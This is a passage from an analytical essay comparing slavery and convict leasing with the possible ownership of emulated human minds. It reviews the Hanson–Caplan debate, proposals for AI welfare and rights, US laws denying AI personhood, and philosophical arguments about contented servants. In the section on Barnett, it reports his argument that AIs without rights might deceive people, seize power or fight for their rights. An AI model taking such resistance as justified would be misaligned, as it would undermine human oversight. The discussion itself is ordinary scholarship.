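Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade should have given Jamaica's planters the same motive, yet the enslaved population there kept shrinking. One reason was that the population was ageing, and another was probably that rest was expensive on a sugar estate. When every hour in the cane field is worth money, *c* can rise as fast as *L*.

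The work lost to rest may also explain why Virginia's prison neglected prisoners less than the railroad did. The state lost no more than the railroad when a prisoner died, so on *L* alone both should have neglected him equally. But a prison that was not trying to get the most work out of a man gave up little by letting him rest or see a doctor. Mississippi is harder to explain this way, because its prison farms made money. The state replaced leasing with cotton farms of its own in 1895, and by 1903, according to Johnson, the death rate had fallen to a third of its old average while the farms earned at least $50,000 a year. His death rate figure needs some caution, because he was urging Georgia to copy the farms, and one of them became Parchman, where a federal judge found conditions unconstitutional in 1972. If the figure is roughly right, officials who answered to voters treated prisoners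 better than lessees did, even when the farms were making money.

### What the formula leaves out

John Hoover and Simeon Souther each tortured his own slave to death, destroying property worth hundreds of dollars. A holder who cared only about money would never do this. The formula treats harm as the result of saving money on care, so it cannot account for people who would give up money to hurt someone.

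It also leaves out resistance. Prisoners could make neglect expensive, though at great risk to themselves. In July 1886, 109 convicts at a Georgia senator's coal mines barricaded themselves in their quarters and demanded better food, an end to corporal punishment and the dismissal of a cruel overseer, according to Who Built America?'s *Convict Leasing in the South*. In 1908 a newspaper reported that about fifty convicts had set fire to one of the Pratt Mines near Birmingham and tried to escape, and that nine of them had died.

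U.S. Steel acquired the Pratt Mines in 1907, when it bought the company that ran them. Its chairman, Elbert Gary, had a reputation as a progressive employer, and he later said that he had ordered an immediate end to convict labour. Conditions improved, and deaths fell from fifty-eight in 1908 to eighteen in 1911, though part of that fall may reflect the state's cut in the supply of prisoners during 1911. But the company kept using convicts until at least late 1912. When numbers ran short, one of its managers went to the state's convict bureau in person to demand more. Its local president explained that convicts guaranteed a supply of coal if free miners went on strike. The company's concern for its reputation seems to have led it to improve conditions in the prison, but not to give up convict labour.

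Public disgust did not end leasing quickly anywhere else either. Brinkley writes that newspapers and journals in every state had reported the abuses within two years of the system's start, and usually repeated the reports at each election. Mancini concludes that leasing ended mainly because of rising lease prices and years of economic decline, and that moral opposition played only a minor part. Once a convict cost about as much as a free worker, leasing him brought little profit. Alabama was the last state to stop, in 1928, four years after the death of a prisoner whose torturers had lowered him into a vat of boiling water.

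## Emulated workers: forecasts of ownership and proposals for protection

States gave up convict leasing mainly because convicts stopped being cheaper than free workers. In 2016 the economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, colleagues at George Mason University, had an argument about emulations that depended on the same comparison. Hanson had just published *The Age of Em*, and Caplan thought he had badly underestimated how profitable it would be to own the emulated workers described in the book.

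### Caplan's forecast

Caplan reviewed the book for the economics website Econlib. Hanson expects firms to copy a tiny number of carefully chosen people, and Caplan asked why they would not choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. He also asked why an em's creator would not use threats. Hanson had written that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, which suggests it is of little use to them. Caplan answered that free workers would quit if a boss tried it. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and Caplan thinks fear of execution motivated them very well.

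Caplan is right that modern offices provide little evidence about how coercion works on people who cannot leave. But Stalin also gave those scientists cars, houses and large prizes, so it is hard to know how much fear contributed.

Hanson complained that he was still waiting for an actual argument. Caplan replied with five steps:

1. Most people would not see ems as human, and neither would their legal systems.
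2. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what situation each copy woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would decide out of self-interest.
3. Barriers aside, an employer has only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is that he does not know exactly what they can do. He could also select docile personalities.
4. Copying would tell him what they can do. He makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death reasons to excel, and records the results. Then he demands the same performance from every other copy, under threat of horrible pain.
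5. Nothing would end this arrangement. Kind treatment would cost more as the em economy grew, and ems bred for docility would not organise a rebellion.

He concludes that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". This does not trouble him, because he doubts that ems would be conscious, and without consciousness they would feel no pain.

The first step rests on Caplan's view of sympathy. In another post, he writes that the United States would not enslave Canada even if it could do so at a profit, because few Americans would consider the idea. He expects people to show no such restraint towards ems, and to treat them worse than other mammals and more like characters in a video game. Part of his evidence is *The Twilight Zone*, in which people change their attitude as soon as they learn that someone is a machine. One of his readers replied with a short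 story in which a man feels terrible guilt about hurting a robot. Neither work of fiction is clearly better evidence than the other.

The first step may matter less than Caplan thinks, since the Barbados assembly enslaved people whom it knew to be human.

The fourth step works best when output is easy to count. The owner who counted Manuel Vidau's cigars in Cuba already had the kind of information that Caplan describes. An engineer's or a lawyer's work is harder to measure. Hanson pointed out in the comments on the first review that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. An employer could allow for this by running a test copy for longer, but the copy would still not have met the same customers as the worker.

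### Hanson's four packages of control

In his Overcoming Bias survey of the economics of slavery, Hanson describes four common ways of dividing up the rights over a person's pain, actions and income. The last two examples in the table come from Cuba.

| Package | Who directs the work | Use of pain | Who gets the income | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner, in detail | Constant threat, often carried out | The owner | Picking cotton, rowing a galley |
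| Mixed control | The worker decides many details | Rare | The worker may keep a remainder | Domestic slaves |
| Debt | The worker, who mostly chooses the job and home too | Held back for rare cases | The worker, after a fixed payment or a percentage | Vidau under his next owner, finding his own work and handing over $4.50 a week |
| Ransom | The worker, sometimes with family or friends who helped to pay | Depends on who now holds any debt | The worker, after any debt | Maria Luisa Picard, who bought her freedom |

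Hanson thinks the most productive package tends to prevail. Full control suits plantations and mines but works badly for complex jobs, because workers with no stake in the result have little reason to use their judgement and good reason to sabotage the work. He expects most em jobs to be complex. For these, the debt package would get about as much out of a worker as ownership, with less damage to motivation. An em who ran short of money could also stay free by running more slowly, which costs less.

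He adds that the first ems would arrive in a world that forbids slavery. But he concedes that attitudes might change, and that full control would probably be more efficient for some jobs. If the law allowed it, copies of a single productive slave could fill all of those jobs.

Enslaved people made up about a third of the population of the American South, not about 10% as Hanson says. The 1860 census counted nearly four million of them among some twelve million inhabitants of the slave states. Hanson also gives 10% for the Roman Empire and says that slaves were usually a minority, but in Saint-Domingue they were close to nine in ten. A society can therefore consist almost entirely of slaves if traders supply them cheaply and the work suits full control. Copying would supply workers far more cheaply than slave ships did, so Hanson's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that em jobs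 would be complex.

He also found no evidence that slave buyers cared about docility. Yet he reports that they paid more for a person sold with a guarantee against running away, and less for one whose owner had chosen to sell than for one whose owner had to. Buyers presumably suspected that an owner who chose to sell was getting rid of a troublemaker. Both facts support Caplan, though neither is evidence that buyers wanted people without personalities.

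### What an owner could take from a worker on subsistence wages

A reader commented on Hanson's post that if em wages fall as low as he predicts, an owner would have hardly anything to steal from an em. Suppose the hardware for one em costs $100 a day and a free em earns $100.10. A firm that owns the em saves ten cents a day in wages. It loses money if guarding the em costs more than that, or if resentment lowers the em's output by more than about 0.1%.

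This is a good argument against owning ems to save on wages, but an owner might instead want more work from them. If the threat of pain raised output by 5%, the firm would gain about $5 a day, fifty times what it saved in wages. Hanson's free ems would also have leisure time and perhaps a long retirement, both of which take up hardware that an owner could use for work. Low wages therefore protect ems only if coercion does not make them more productive, and Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether it does.

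Hanson seems right on that point about skilled work. Slave owners in Havana had every legal means of coercion, but many let slaves find their own jobs. Caplan's forecast is more convincing for simple jobs with countable output, if such jobs still exist and ordinary software does not do them more cheaply. Both men assume slavery will spread only where the law allows it.

### Tait's five tiers

Several writers have proposed laws to protect artificial minds. Of the proposals below, only the one by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman discusses emulations by name. The others concern AI in general.

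Izak Tait's *Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes the proposal closest to a slave code. Tait recommends keeping conscious AI as property, with welfare protections, until the public is ready to accept it as free. He argues on political grounds that people put their own kind first and fear losing control, so legislators who would never vote for AI civil rights might vote for AI welfare. He also hopes the ugly history of slavery would create pressure to improve the arrangement.

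Surveys that Tait collected earlier, in *How to Integrate Conscious AI into Society* (2025), suggest that he is right about public opinion. In answer to one question, 76% of respondents agree that torturing sentient artificial beings is wrong, and in answer to another, 71% support the right of humans to own and trade artificial beings. The slave codes made roughly the same compromise. His forecast of how opinion would develop is much weaker. He calculates that a law modelled on animal welfare would reach 90% approval eleven years after it passed, but his formula lets approval grow exponentially without a ceiling, and by the eleventh year its public-opinion term is about 128%.

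His framework scores each AI on consciousness, self-awareness and agency, and sorts it into one of five tiers.

| Tier | What the AI is like | Status | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | None of the three | Property | Nothing |
| 2. Agent | Acts with some autonomy, but is not conscious | Property | Nothing, though its owner's liability grows with its autonomy |
| 3. Sentient system | Can suffer, but cannot operate independently | Property | Protection like that of animals, including against destruction without good reason |
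| 4. Slave | Conscious, self-aware and fully independent | Property | The same, plus protection from deactivation and destruction |
| 5. Second-class citizen | Equal to a human on all three | Free | Most civil rights, but no vote and no reproduction without government permission |

The lowest of the three scores decides the tier. In Tait's notation,

Tier(*x*) = min{τ_c(*x*), τ_s(*x*), τ_a(*x*)}

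where the three terms are the tiers that *x* reaches on consciousness, self-awareness and agency. An AI that reaches tier 2 on consciousness, tier 3 on self-awareness and tier 2 on agency therefore belongs in tier 2.

This rule could leave out the minds that most need help. A mind that suffered intensely but could hardly act would score low on agency and get no protection. For systems that contain several selves, Tait sets a minimum level of protection based on consciousness alone, and it would be better to apply that minimum to every system.

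Tait does not mention emulations, but a faithful copy of a human should go straight to tier 5. Proving that it belongs there would be difficult, because he requires confident evidence of consciousness, which neuroscientists cannot yet provide for any machine. He also requires all three scores to reach the average for unimpaired adults. Roughly half of all adults are below average on any one score, so about half of humanity or more would not qualify for freedom under his test.

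Owners would also have a reason to cheat, because they would lose their property when it reached tier 5. Tait wants safeguards against rigging the thresholds, but an owner could instead keep an AI's agency score down by restricting what it was able to do. Miguel Vieta bribed both valuers in Havana over a woman worth a few hundred pesos, and a successful emulation might be worth far more.

### Whether enslaved people had no protections

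Tait says that slaves in Britain and North America had no rights before abolition, the same as an AI in tier 2. He later repeats that AI in tier 4 would have "far greater rights" than slaves had during the Atlantic slave trade.

This is wrong as a description of the law. South Carolina and Britain's Leeward Islands both required owners to feed their slaves, and courts sentenced Arthur Hodge and John Hoover to death for murdering people they owned. Tier 4's ban on destroying an AI sets about the same limit on owners as the Southern courts did.

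If Tait means that slaves got little benefit from these laws, he is mostly right, but that undermines his main reassurance, which is that AI slaves would differ from human ones by having "state-enforced protections". Enslaved people also had legal protections, which officials usually failed to enforce, so Tait needs to show that his regulators would do better. He proposes published tests, outside audits, certificates for firms that comply, and perhaps a state-appointed guardian to act for the AI, much as the síndico acted for slaves in Cuba. These measures are sensible, but Cuba's síndicos got their results mainly by helping people change owners or buy their freedom, and a tier 4 AI could do neither.

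### Bostrom and Shulman: inspectors inside the computer

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) state flatly in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Their propositions are tentative, but together they go much further than Tait's scheme.

Bostrom and Shulman support two principles that would rule out treating an emulation as a lesser being because it is a machine. Under these principles, beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they came to exist. Their main aim is to stop digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". They allow some legal differences, such as limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, and accept that the principles may need narrowing to be politically feasible. Narrowing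 them may be realistic for voting, but feasibility was also the argument for Canning's reforms, which postponed freedom.

They hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. But they do not think consent is enough, because if employers wanted compliant workers, one unusually compliant person could make enough copies of himself to form a huge exploited underclass.

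Their most original ideas concern enforcement. Someone could create, imprison, torture or kill a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone outside noticing. They therefore want society to be able to monitor any hardware that could hold such a mind, with something like a child protection service for the minds inside. The inspector could be a digital mind with access to everything, which would report any crime and then erase its memory of the visit to protect legitimate secrets. Its code could be public so that all sides could check how it worked. They also suggest letting a saved earlier version of a mind review and veto changes to its later self.

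Zeb Ward, the Arkansas lessee who called his convict business private, could not have used privacy as an excuse to turn away an inspector that forgets what it sees. But Alabama's inspectors saw the convicts in 1880 and still reported good treatment, while working for a government that profited from convict labor. An inspector with public code could have the same conflict of interest. Bostrom and Shulman also concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

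### A ban on extreme harm

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Basic Rights for AIs* proposes a much narrower protection for AI systems, modelled on Article 5 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which forbids torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. AI systems would not gain the right to own property, make contracts or vote. The idea has precedent, since children and animals are already protected from cruelty without having full legal independence. To support the ban, the centre suggests welfare assessments, audits of how developers train their systems, and limits on experiments that might cause suffering.

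The proposal covers AI of any design, so it would presumably include emulations. Its main advantage is its modesty, since a legislator could support it while believing only that AI might be conscious, and without giving AI any power over people.

The centre does not borrow Article 4 of the same declaration, though, which forbids slavery, and that omission matters for an emulated human. A company could obey a ban on torture while it owned an emulation, worked it every waking hour and sold copies of it. Colin Dayan argued that slave law made ordinary cruelties look moderate by forbidding the worst ones, and that criticism might apply here too. Still, Mira would have been better off if North Carolina had had a rule that let a court stop John Hoover before she died.

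### Barnett's case for economic rights

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, objects to the whole approach. He writes that people who campaign for AI welfare tend to treat AIs as passive beings who need someone else to protect them. He says this makes sense for pigs, but advanced AIs will be able to talk, plan, negotiate and use the legal system. He thinks they will be more like human adults, whose well-being depends above all on being free to choose their work, earn money and own things. He describes the current legal position of AIs as functionally the same as slavery.

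He argues on practical grounds that an AI with welfare protection but no legal autonomy depends entirely on outsiders to notice abuse and act. If it could own the hardware it runs on, or choose who operates it, it could escape an abuser without waiting for an inspector. He also argues that AIs who can get what they want by trading would have less reason to deceive people or seize power.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared, objected that the change of emphasis would favour the strongest minds, who will need the least help, and neglect weaker ones. The commenter also thought that torture was far more serious than being unable to start a business. Barnett replied that sophisticated minds will be cheap, so economic rights could matter to a vast number of them, and that such rights would help prevent torture. He also warned that if governments wait, AIs may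 fight for their rights.

Another commenter questioned Barnett's reliance on communication, noting that Americans could talk to the people they enslaved and could have made agreements with them, but enslaved them anyway. Barnett answered that communication makes peaceful trade possible, while laws and incentives determine whether it happens. That is a fair reply, but it means that AIs would first need the legal rights, and the people who would have to grant those rights benefit from withholding them.

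Others would avoid the problem by never creating minds that can suffer. Barnett, however, does not think there is a real boundary between sentient and non-sentient beings, and he cares more about what a mind wants than about what it feels.

The Cuban case partly supports him, since the fifty-peso rule outlasted the articles on food and whipping. But slaves needed money to use the rule, and Hanson's ems would have almost none. Vidau kept roughly a quarter to a third of his wages. An em that earned 0.1% more than its running costs would need a thousand years to save enough to cover one year of them, so a right to buy hardware would be of little use to it. The right to choose an operator would be more useful, since it costs nothing to exercise if another operator wants the worker.

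### Bryson's exception for clones

Tait cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's famous book chapter "Robots Should Be Slaves" in support of keeping AI under human control, but her view is nearly the opposite of his. In a blog post that she updated several times between 2016 and 2021, Bryson agrees that people should not own moral subjects. She argues that people should not manufacture moral subjects, because they will own whatever they manufacture. The robots she had in mind were tools without the traits that would make owning them wrong, and she thinks nobody should build conscious slaves like Tait's.

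In the same post she writes that "Clones should NOT be slaves." By clones she means the artificial people of *Blade Runner* and of *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". She regards them as modified human clones, not robots. She argues that they would inherit apes' evolved difficulties with being subordinate, so owning them would be unethical and would damage them permanently.

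She does not mention emulations, which have no cloned body. But her reasoning applies to them, because a working copy of a human brain would include whatever makes people suffer under a master. She would presumably still apply her general rule first and advise against making one for sale.

Bryson no longer says in her talks that robots should be slaves. She had assumed everyone knew humans could not be slaves, so the phrase would plainly mean that robots were not human. She now thinks nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking the history of human slavery.

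### State laws against AI personhood

By late October 2026, four US states had passed laws against treating AI as a legal person: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which still lists Tennessee's bill as pending, counts at least nine states that have passed or considered such laws.

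None of the legislators seems to have been thinking about emulations. Idaho's and Utah's laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, and similar bills elsewhere are partly a reaction to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers. According to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors in Tennessee were worried about robot chief executives and chatbots running for office. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Oklahoma House passed his bill by 94 votes to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after April 2026.

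Whether these laws would cover an emulation depends on their wording, and Utah's is the more doubtful case. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities, including the courts and the legislature, from granting or recognising legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing, among them artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, weather and nonhuman animals. The definitions, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026), leave "artificial intelligence" undefined and limit "human being" to members of the species *Homo sapiens*.

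An emulation's lawyer could argue that its intelligence is not artificial, because nobody designed it and it is a particular person's intelligence running on artificial hardware. The state would answer that a program is artificial whatever it copies, and that a computer is an inanimate object anyway. The state would probably win. If it lost, Utah's ban would not apply, but the emulation would still have to persuade a court to recognise it as a person.

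Tennessee's law leaves much less room for argument. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, "person" in the state's code now excludes artificial intelligence, computer algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine. An emulation is a software program running on computer hardware. The House vote was 93 to 2.

These votes support the first step of Caplan's argument, since lawmakers are excluding machines from personhood almost unanimously before anyone has built an emulation. But they were voting on chatbots, and might feel differently about an emulation with the memories of someone they knew.

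A state cannot narrow the federal Constitution. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery in the United States without defining who can be a slave. In 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a suit on behalf of five orcas at SeaWorld, holding that the amendment protects only persons. An emulated human would have a better case than an orca, but no court has considered such a case.

Utah's law would still allow minimum welfare standards for emulations. It denies personhood to animals as well as AI, yet Utah punishes cruelty to animals, so the legislature could also ban the torture of emulations. An emulation would then have legal protection but no standing to enforce it. If a company owned the computer it ran on, its position would be much like that of a slave under the Code Noir, except that the slave could complain to the king's attorney.

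Some pending bills go further and deny that AI can feel anything. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from owning property or running companies, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The sponsor was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, and he answered that humans bear God's image. Missouri has a similar bill. Laws like these would make a welfare floor hard to justify, since a court could not easily convict someone of cruelty to something the law defines as unable to suffer. The slave codes considered here did not go that far, and the people who drafted them wrote about cruelty to slaves as something that really happened.

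None of the laws or bills has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. The Regulatory Review suggests making legislators renew them after ten years, or reconsider them if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged Utah's law in court as vague and unconstitutional (*Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, 2025). The case was still pending in June 2026. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the group had no right to sue the governor and the attorney general, because the law gives neither of them anything to enforce. That is probably true, since a judge can apply the law by refusing to recognise whoever is asking for help.

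## What would remain wrong if the welfare floor were kept

Suppose Utah did ban cruelty to emulations and every company obeyed. Each emulation gets the rest and running time it is due, nobody hurts them, and the inspectors are honest, but the companies still own them. No slave society kept its own rules this well, so we can't learn from history what would still be wrong, and philosophers have had to imagine such a case instead.

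### Juba and Camaica

R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, did so in "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979). The Japanese army had used him for forced labour when he was a prisoner of war. He was a utilitarian who held that the right act is the one that best satisfies everybody's preferences, counting each person equally. Opponents said that such a theory would have to approve of slavery if the benefits were large enough, and Hare replied by describing a place where they are.

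In *Slaves and Citizens* (1985), the philosopher Stephen Clark summarises Hare's example of an imaginary island, Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all and uses no cruel or unusual punishments. The people of neighbouring Camaica are free but poor, and they regularly try to become slaves in Juba. According to Clark, Hare concedes that it would be right not to abolish slavery in such a place. Clark also notes that Hare defines a slave as someone whose rights, if any, come entirely from laws she had no part in making, and who cannot appeal against her owner. Juba's slaves therefore lack standing even though they have a welfare floor.

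Hare still condemned slavery in the real world. He thought that masters were unlikely to treat slaves humanely and that their moral sense would gradually decay. In his view, slavery was wrong because it would generally increase misery, rather than because it violated fundamental rights. This makes the verdict depend on evidence. *Slavery and Utilitarianism*, a post by a philosophy student writing as natcphd (2013), quotes Hare's admission that a utilitarian cannot condemn slavery in advance of the facts and has to study history to show that it produces misery.

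The history of the slave codes mostly supports Hare, but much of his evidence would no longer apply if the floor were perfectly enforced. An owner's wish to starve or flog people matters much less if he can't do it. Hare's point about the corruption of masters holds up better. A limit on whipping does not limit an owner's political influence, and Havana's planters used theirs to stop the instruction of 1789 from taking effect. Owners who obey a floor today may persuade the legislature to lower it within twenty years. But this too is a prediction, and a guarantee that the floor would stay in place would answer it.

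Hare could also point to preferences, since an emulation that wants to be free loses something every day even if it never feels pain. But under his theory he would have to weigh that loss against the company's profits and the convenience of perhaps millions of customers, and he could no longer count it if the company edited away the wish for freedom. Mark Gubrud raised a similar possibility in the thread that natcphd had started. He asked whether making slaves happy through drugs, surgery or genetic engineering, if that could be done, might be a way to maximise utility, and nobody there answered him.

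The choice of islands matters too. Clark points out that inefficient government is to blame for the state of Camaica, so its people's preference for Juba over poverty is little evidence that Juba needs slaves to be prosperous. Another contributor to the thread, DanielLC, argued that any work worth doing would still get done after abolition because somebody would pay for it. He wrote that he would have had more sympathy for slavery with laws against abuse if abuse were simple to recognise. One person might accept longer hours for better conditions, and another the reverse. Employees can choose for themselves, whereas a legal minimum is the same for everyone.

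Free emulations could easily end up in something like Camaica, since Hanson expects their wages to be barely above the cost of hardware. An owned emulation with guaranteed running time might then be better off than a free one that has to slow down whenever work is short. But a government that could guarantee running time to owned emulations could presumably do the same for free ones.

### Power that the owner never uses

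The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner would object to Juba however well its masters behaved. They revived the Roman republican idea that a free person, unlike a slave, does not live at another's mercy. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans used the word *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. Domination in this sense means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other person uses it. *Not Subjects of the Market, but Subject to the Market*, an article on capitalist slavery, makes the point that a benevolent master therefore dominates just as much as a cruel one. Skinner adds that people who know they depend on someone's goodwill start to censor themselves, even if nobody has threatened them.

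A welfare floor takes only some decisions away from the owner. A company might no longer decide whether an emulation rests, but it would still decide what the emulation worked on, who it talked to, who could buy it and, unless the law covered deletion, whether it ran next year. Legislators could keep adding protections until owners had almost no decisions left, but that would nearly abolish ownership. An emulation with no vote and no right to sue would also depend on legislators' goodwill.

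Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference, think a master's unused power matters only to the extent that he is likely to use it. If a slave has to flatter his master to stay safe, he has already lost the option of being rude without consequences, and their theory can count that as a loss of freedom. On their account, a perfectly reliable welfare floor would make an emulation freer in everything the floor covered. That seems right, but it does little to defend ownership, because a company that has bought a worker will almost certainly use its power to direct the work.

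Pettit's view also has an awkward result. He holds that only agents, whether individuals or groups, can dominate, so a market cannot. A free emulation that must accept any job on offer or stop running might therefore not be dominated by anybody, while a comfortable one owned by a considerate company would be, even though many people would choose to be the owned one.

### Kin and honour

The sociologist Orlando Patterson doubted that property distinguished slavery from other relationships. He argued that people have property claims over others in many relationships, and that American sports teams have bought and sold players who were not considered slaves. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), he compared dozens of slaveholding societies and defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons."

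Natal alienation means losing the claims that other people have by birth. Slaves had parents, children and often partners whom they loved, but outsiders did not have to respect those ties, and an owner could end them with a sale. Slaves also had no honour of their own, because their place in society came only through the master. Patterson called the combination social death. The historian Vincent Brown has criticised other scholars for treating social death as a description of how enslaved people lived, when much of what they did, from funerals to revolts, was an effort to resist it. Brown's criticism is fair, but it does not change the fact that under most of the codes a mother who resisted a sale had no right to prevent it.

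For an emulation, the loss could be unusually complete. It might wake up remembering a husband and two daughters who still live with the woman whose brain the company scanned. The daughters might not want to meet it, and no court has decided what it could ask of them. A generous owner could arrange calls and visits, and a legislature could make these part of the welfare floor, much as Louis XIV restricted the separate sale of spouses and young children. Patterson's account implies that this would not be enough, because the emulation would still have no claim on anyone that it could press for itself. Freeing the emulation would solve only part of the problem, because the daughters cannot have two mothers with equal rights over them.

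Violence is the part of Patterson's definition that fits a well-treated emulation least. He thought masters always relied on force in the end, but such an emulation might never face any. Even without force, a company could stop an emulation from leaving by not copying it elsewhere.

### Frederick Douglass and the best master he ever had

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, had worked under both a harsh master and a fairly decent one. In the mid-1830s his owner, Thomas Auld, hired him out for a year to Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking difficult slaves. Covey whipped him almost every week for the first six months. The next year Auld hired him out to William Freeland. Freeland gave his workers enough food and enough time to eat it, worked them hard but only in daylight, and supplied good tools. Douglass later called Freeland the best master he ever had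 until he became his own master.

Freeland hired Douglass again for a second year. That spring Douglass and several friends planned to escape by canoe up the Chesapeake Bay, but someone betrayed them. In his second autobiography, *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), he explains that hunger and beatings had kept his mind on survival, and that once they stopped he thought about freedom. He writes that a slave with a bad master "aspires to a good master", and that a slave with a good master wishes to have none. He says that as a child he hated slavery itself, not its "mere incidents", by which he means cruelty and want.

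He noticed the same thing about money. When he worked as a ship's caulker in Baltimore, he had to give his weekly wages to Hugh Auld, Thomas's brother. If he brought home six dollars, Auld sometimes gave him six cents as encouragement. Douglass took the coins as an admission that he had a right to the whole sum.

Douglass was exceptional and wrote to win readers over to abolition, but the Cuban petitions support the same conclusion, since few of them seem to have been about rations. Douglass's account also supports Hare's point about the corruption of masters. Hugh Auld's wife, Sophia, had never owned a slave before Douglass arrived, and she began teaching him to read. Her husband told her to stop, and within a few years she got angrier than her husband did if she caught the boy with a newspaper.

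If Frederick Douglass was typical, good treatment would make an emulation with a free person's memories more likely to ask to leave. The company could let it go, refuse, or alter the emulation so that it no longer wanted to leave.

### The legal definition

International law is closer to Douglass's view than to Hare's. The League of Nations' 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The definition does not mention hunger, violence or cruelty. The states agreed to abolish slavery "progressively and as soon as possible", which allowed delay, but they made no exception for slavery in which the enslaved were treated well.

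Australia's High Court tested this in 2008, in the case of Wei Tang, who owned a brothel in Melbourne. Five Thai women had agreed to come to Australia and work off debts of around A$45,000 each. They worked six days a week to pay the debts and kept what they earned on the seventh. Tang fed and housed them adequately, and nobody locked them in. A jury convicted her of slavery offences under a statute based on the 1926 definition. A lower court quashed the conviction, but the High Court restored it. The judges looked at her power to treat the women as things that could be bought and sold, use their labour with almost no restriction, and control their movements, without paying them close to what their work was worth.

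A company that bought emulations, leased them out and kept their earnings would exercise most of those powers however kindly it treated them. But an emulation may not count as a "person" under the definition. The governments of 1926 plainly had human beings in mind, and a court might limit the definition to them. If the court included emulations, good treatment would help the company at sentencing but would not be a defence.

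The definition is less precise than it looks, because employers, parents and prison governors all hold some powers that resemble an owner's. In *The Politics of Slavery*, Laura Brace describes how liberals have often tried to draw a sharp line between slavery and autonomy, and how hard it is to treat slavery as one fixed condition. Some emulations would be hard to classify, such as one that was legally free but could run only on its former owner's machines. An emulation that a company could sell would clearly meet the definition.

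### Minds that want to serve

Douglass wanted to be free, and Tang's workers presumably did not enjoy their terms. Caplan expects firms to prefer docile ems, and a firm with the right tools might go further and make a mind that wanted only to work.

The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended making such minds in two papers, from 2007 and 2011. If a robot truly wants to do laundry, he argues, doing laundry is good for it. Breeders gave labradors a love of retrieving partly to help hunters, and few people think the dogs are victims. The robot's design also doesn't make it worse off, because without that design it would not exist. Petersen knows many readers find the idea repellent, but he gives such gut reactions little weight because they have often been wrong.

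Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object that these servants would lack self-respect. They worry most about an AI that has the moral status of a human but would cheerfully die to satisfy a trivial human wish. Such an AI has failed to see that it matters as much as the people it serves. In another case, designers build a conscious probe to want to plunge into the Sun for the sake of science. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that this is acceptable either, even though the purpose is not trivial. They want designers to leave a mind able to examine its values and change them.

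In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales (2024) makes the more general case, using an example that is difficult for his own argument. The servants he imagines are about as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence and have no desires unconnected with service. He sets aside the objection that people would own them, because they would serve even if nobody owned them. He thinks their creators damage their autonomy, or self-government.

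Bales begins with the servant's desires, all of which come from somebody else's. The servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room and drives because a human wants to be somewhere else. Bales compares it to Thomas Hill's 1973 example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though she at least has other desires. The arrangement is also one-sided, because the master's life is centered on his own desires.

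This part of the argument does not apply to Petersen's laundry robot, which wants clean shirts for their own sake and need not care what any human wants. For that robot, Bales relies on how it came to have the desire. Everyone's desires have outside causes, so he needs a way to tell an ordinary upbringing from manipulation. One test, which he takes from Alfred Mele, is whether a person is practically able to shed an implanted desire. Humans can't shed the desire for food either, but they can revise many of their other desires, while the servant can revise none. Bales prefers to ask whether the creator respected the new being's agency, and a creator who makes someone purely to be useful has not.

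Bales answers the labrador case by pointing out that labradors have many desires that don't suit their owners, such as wanting to keep fetching long after the human has lost interest. He replies to Petersen's point about non-existence that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may do her no harm and still wrong her. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who act wrongly by having a child only in order to sell it into slavery, even if the child's life is worth living.

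Kavka's example works well against the claim that creating someone with a decent life can never be wrong. It gives weaker support to the conclusion about happy servants, because readers probably picture the child growing up to hate being a slave, whereas Bales's servant enjoys its life and is free to leave. Bales claims only that there are strong reasons against making such servants, which other reasons could outweigh. Petersen can no longer argue that nobody has grounds to object, but how bad it would be to make a contented laundry robot remains an open question.

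### When the mind had other wishes first

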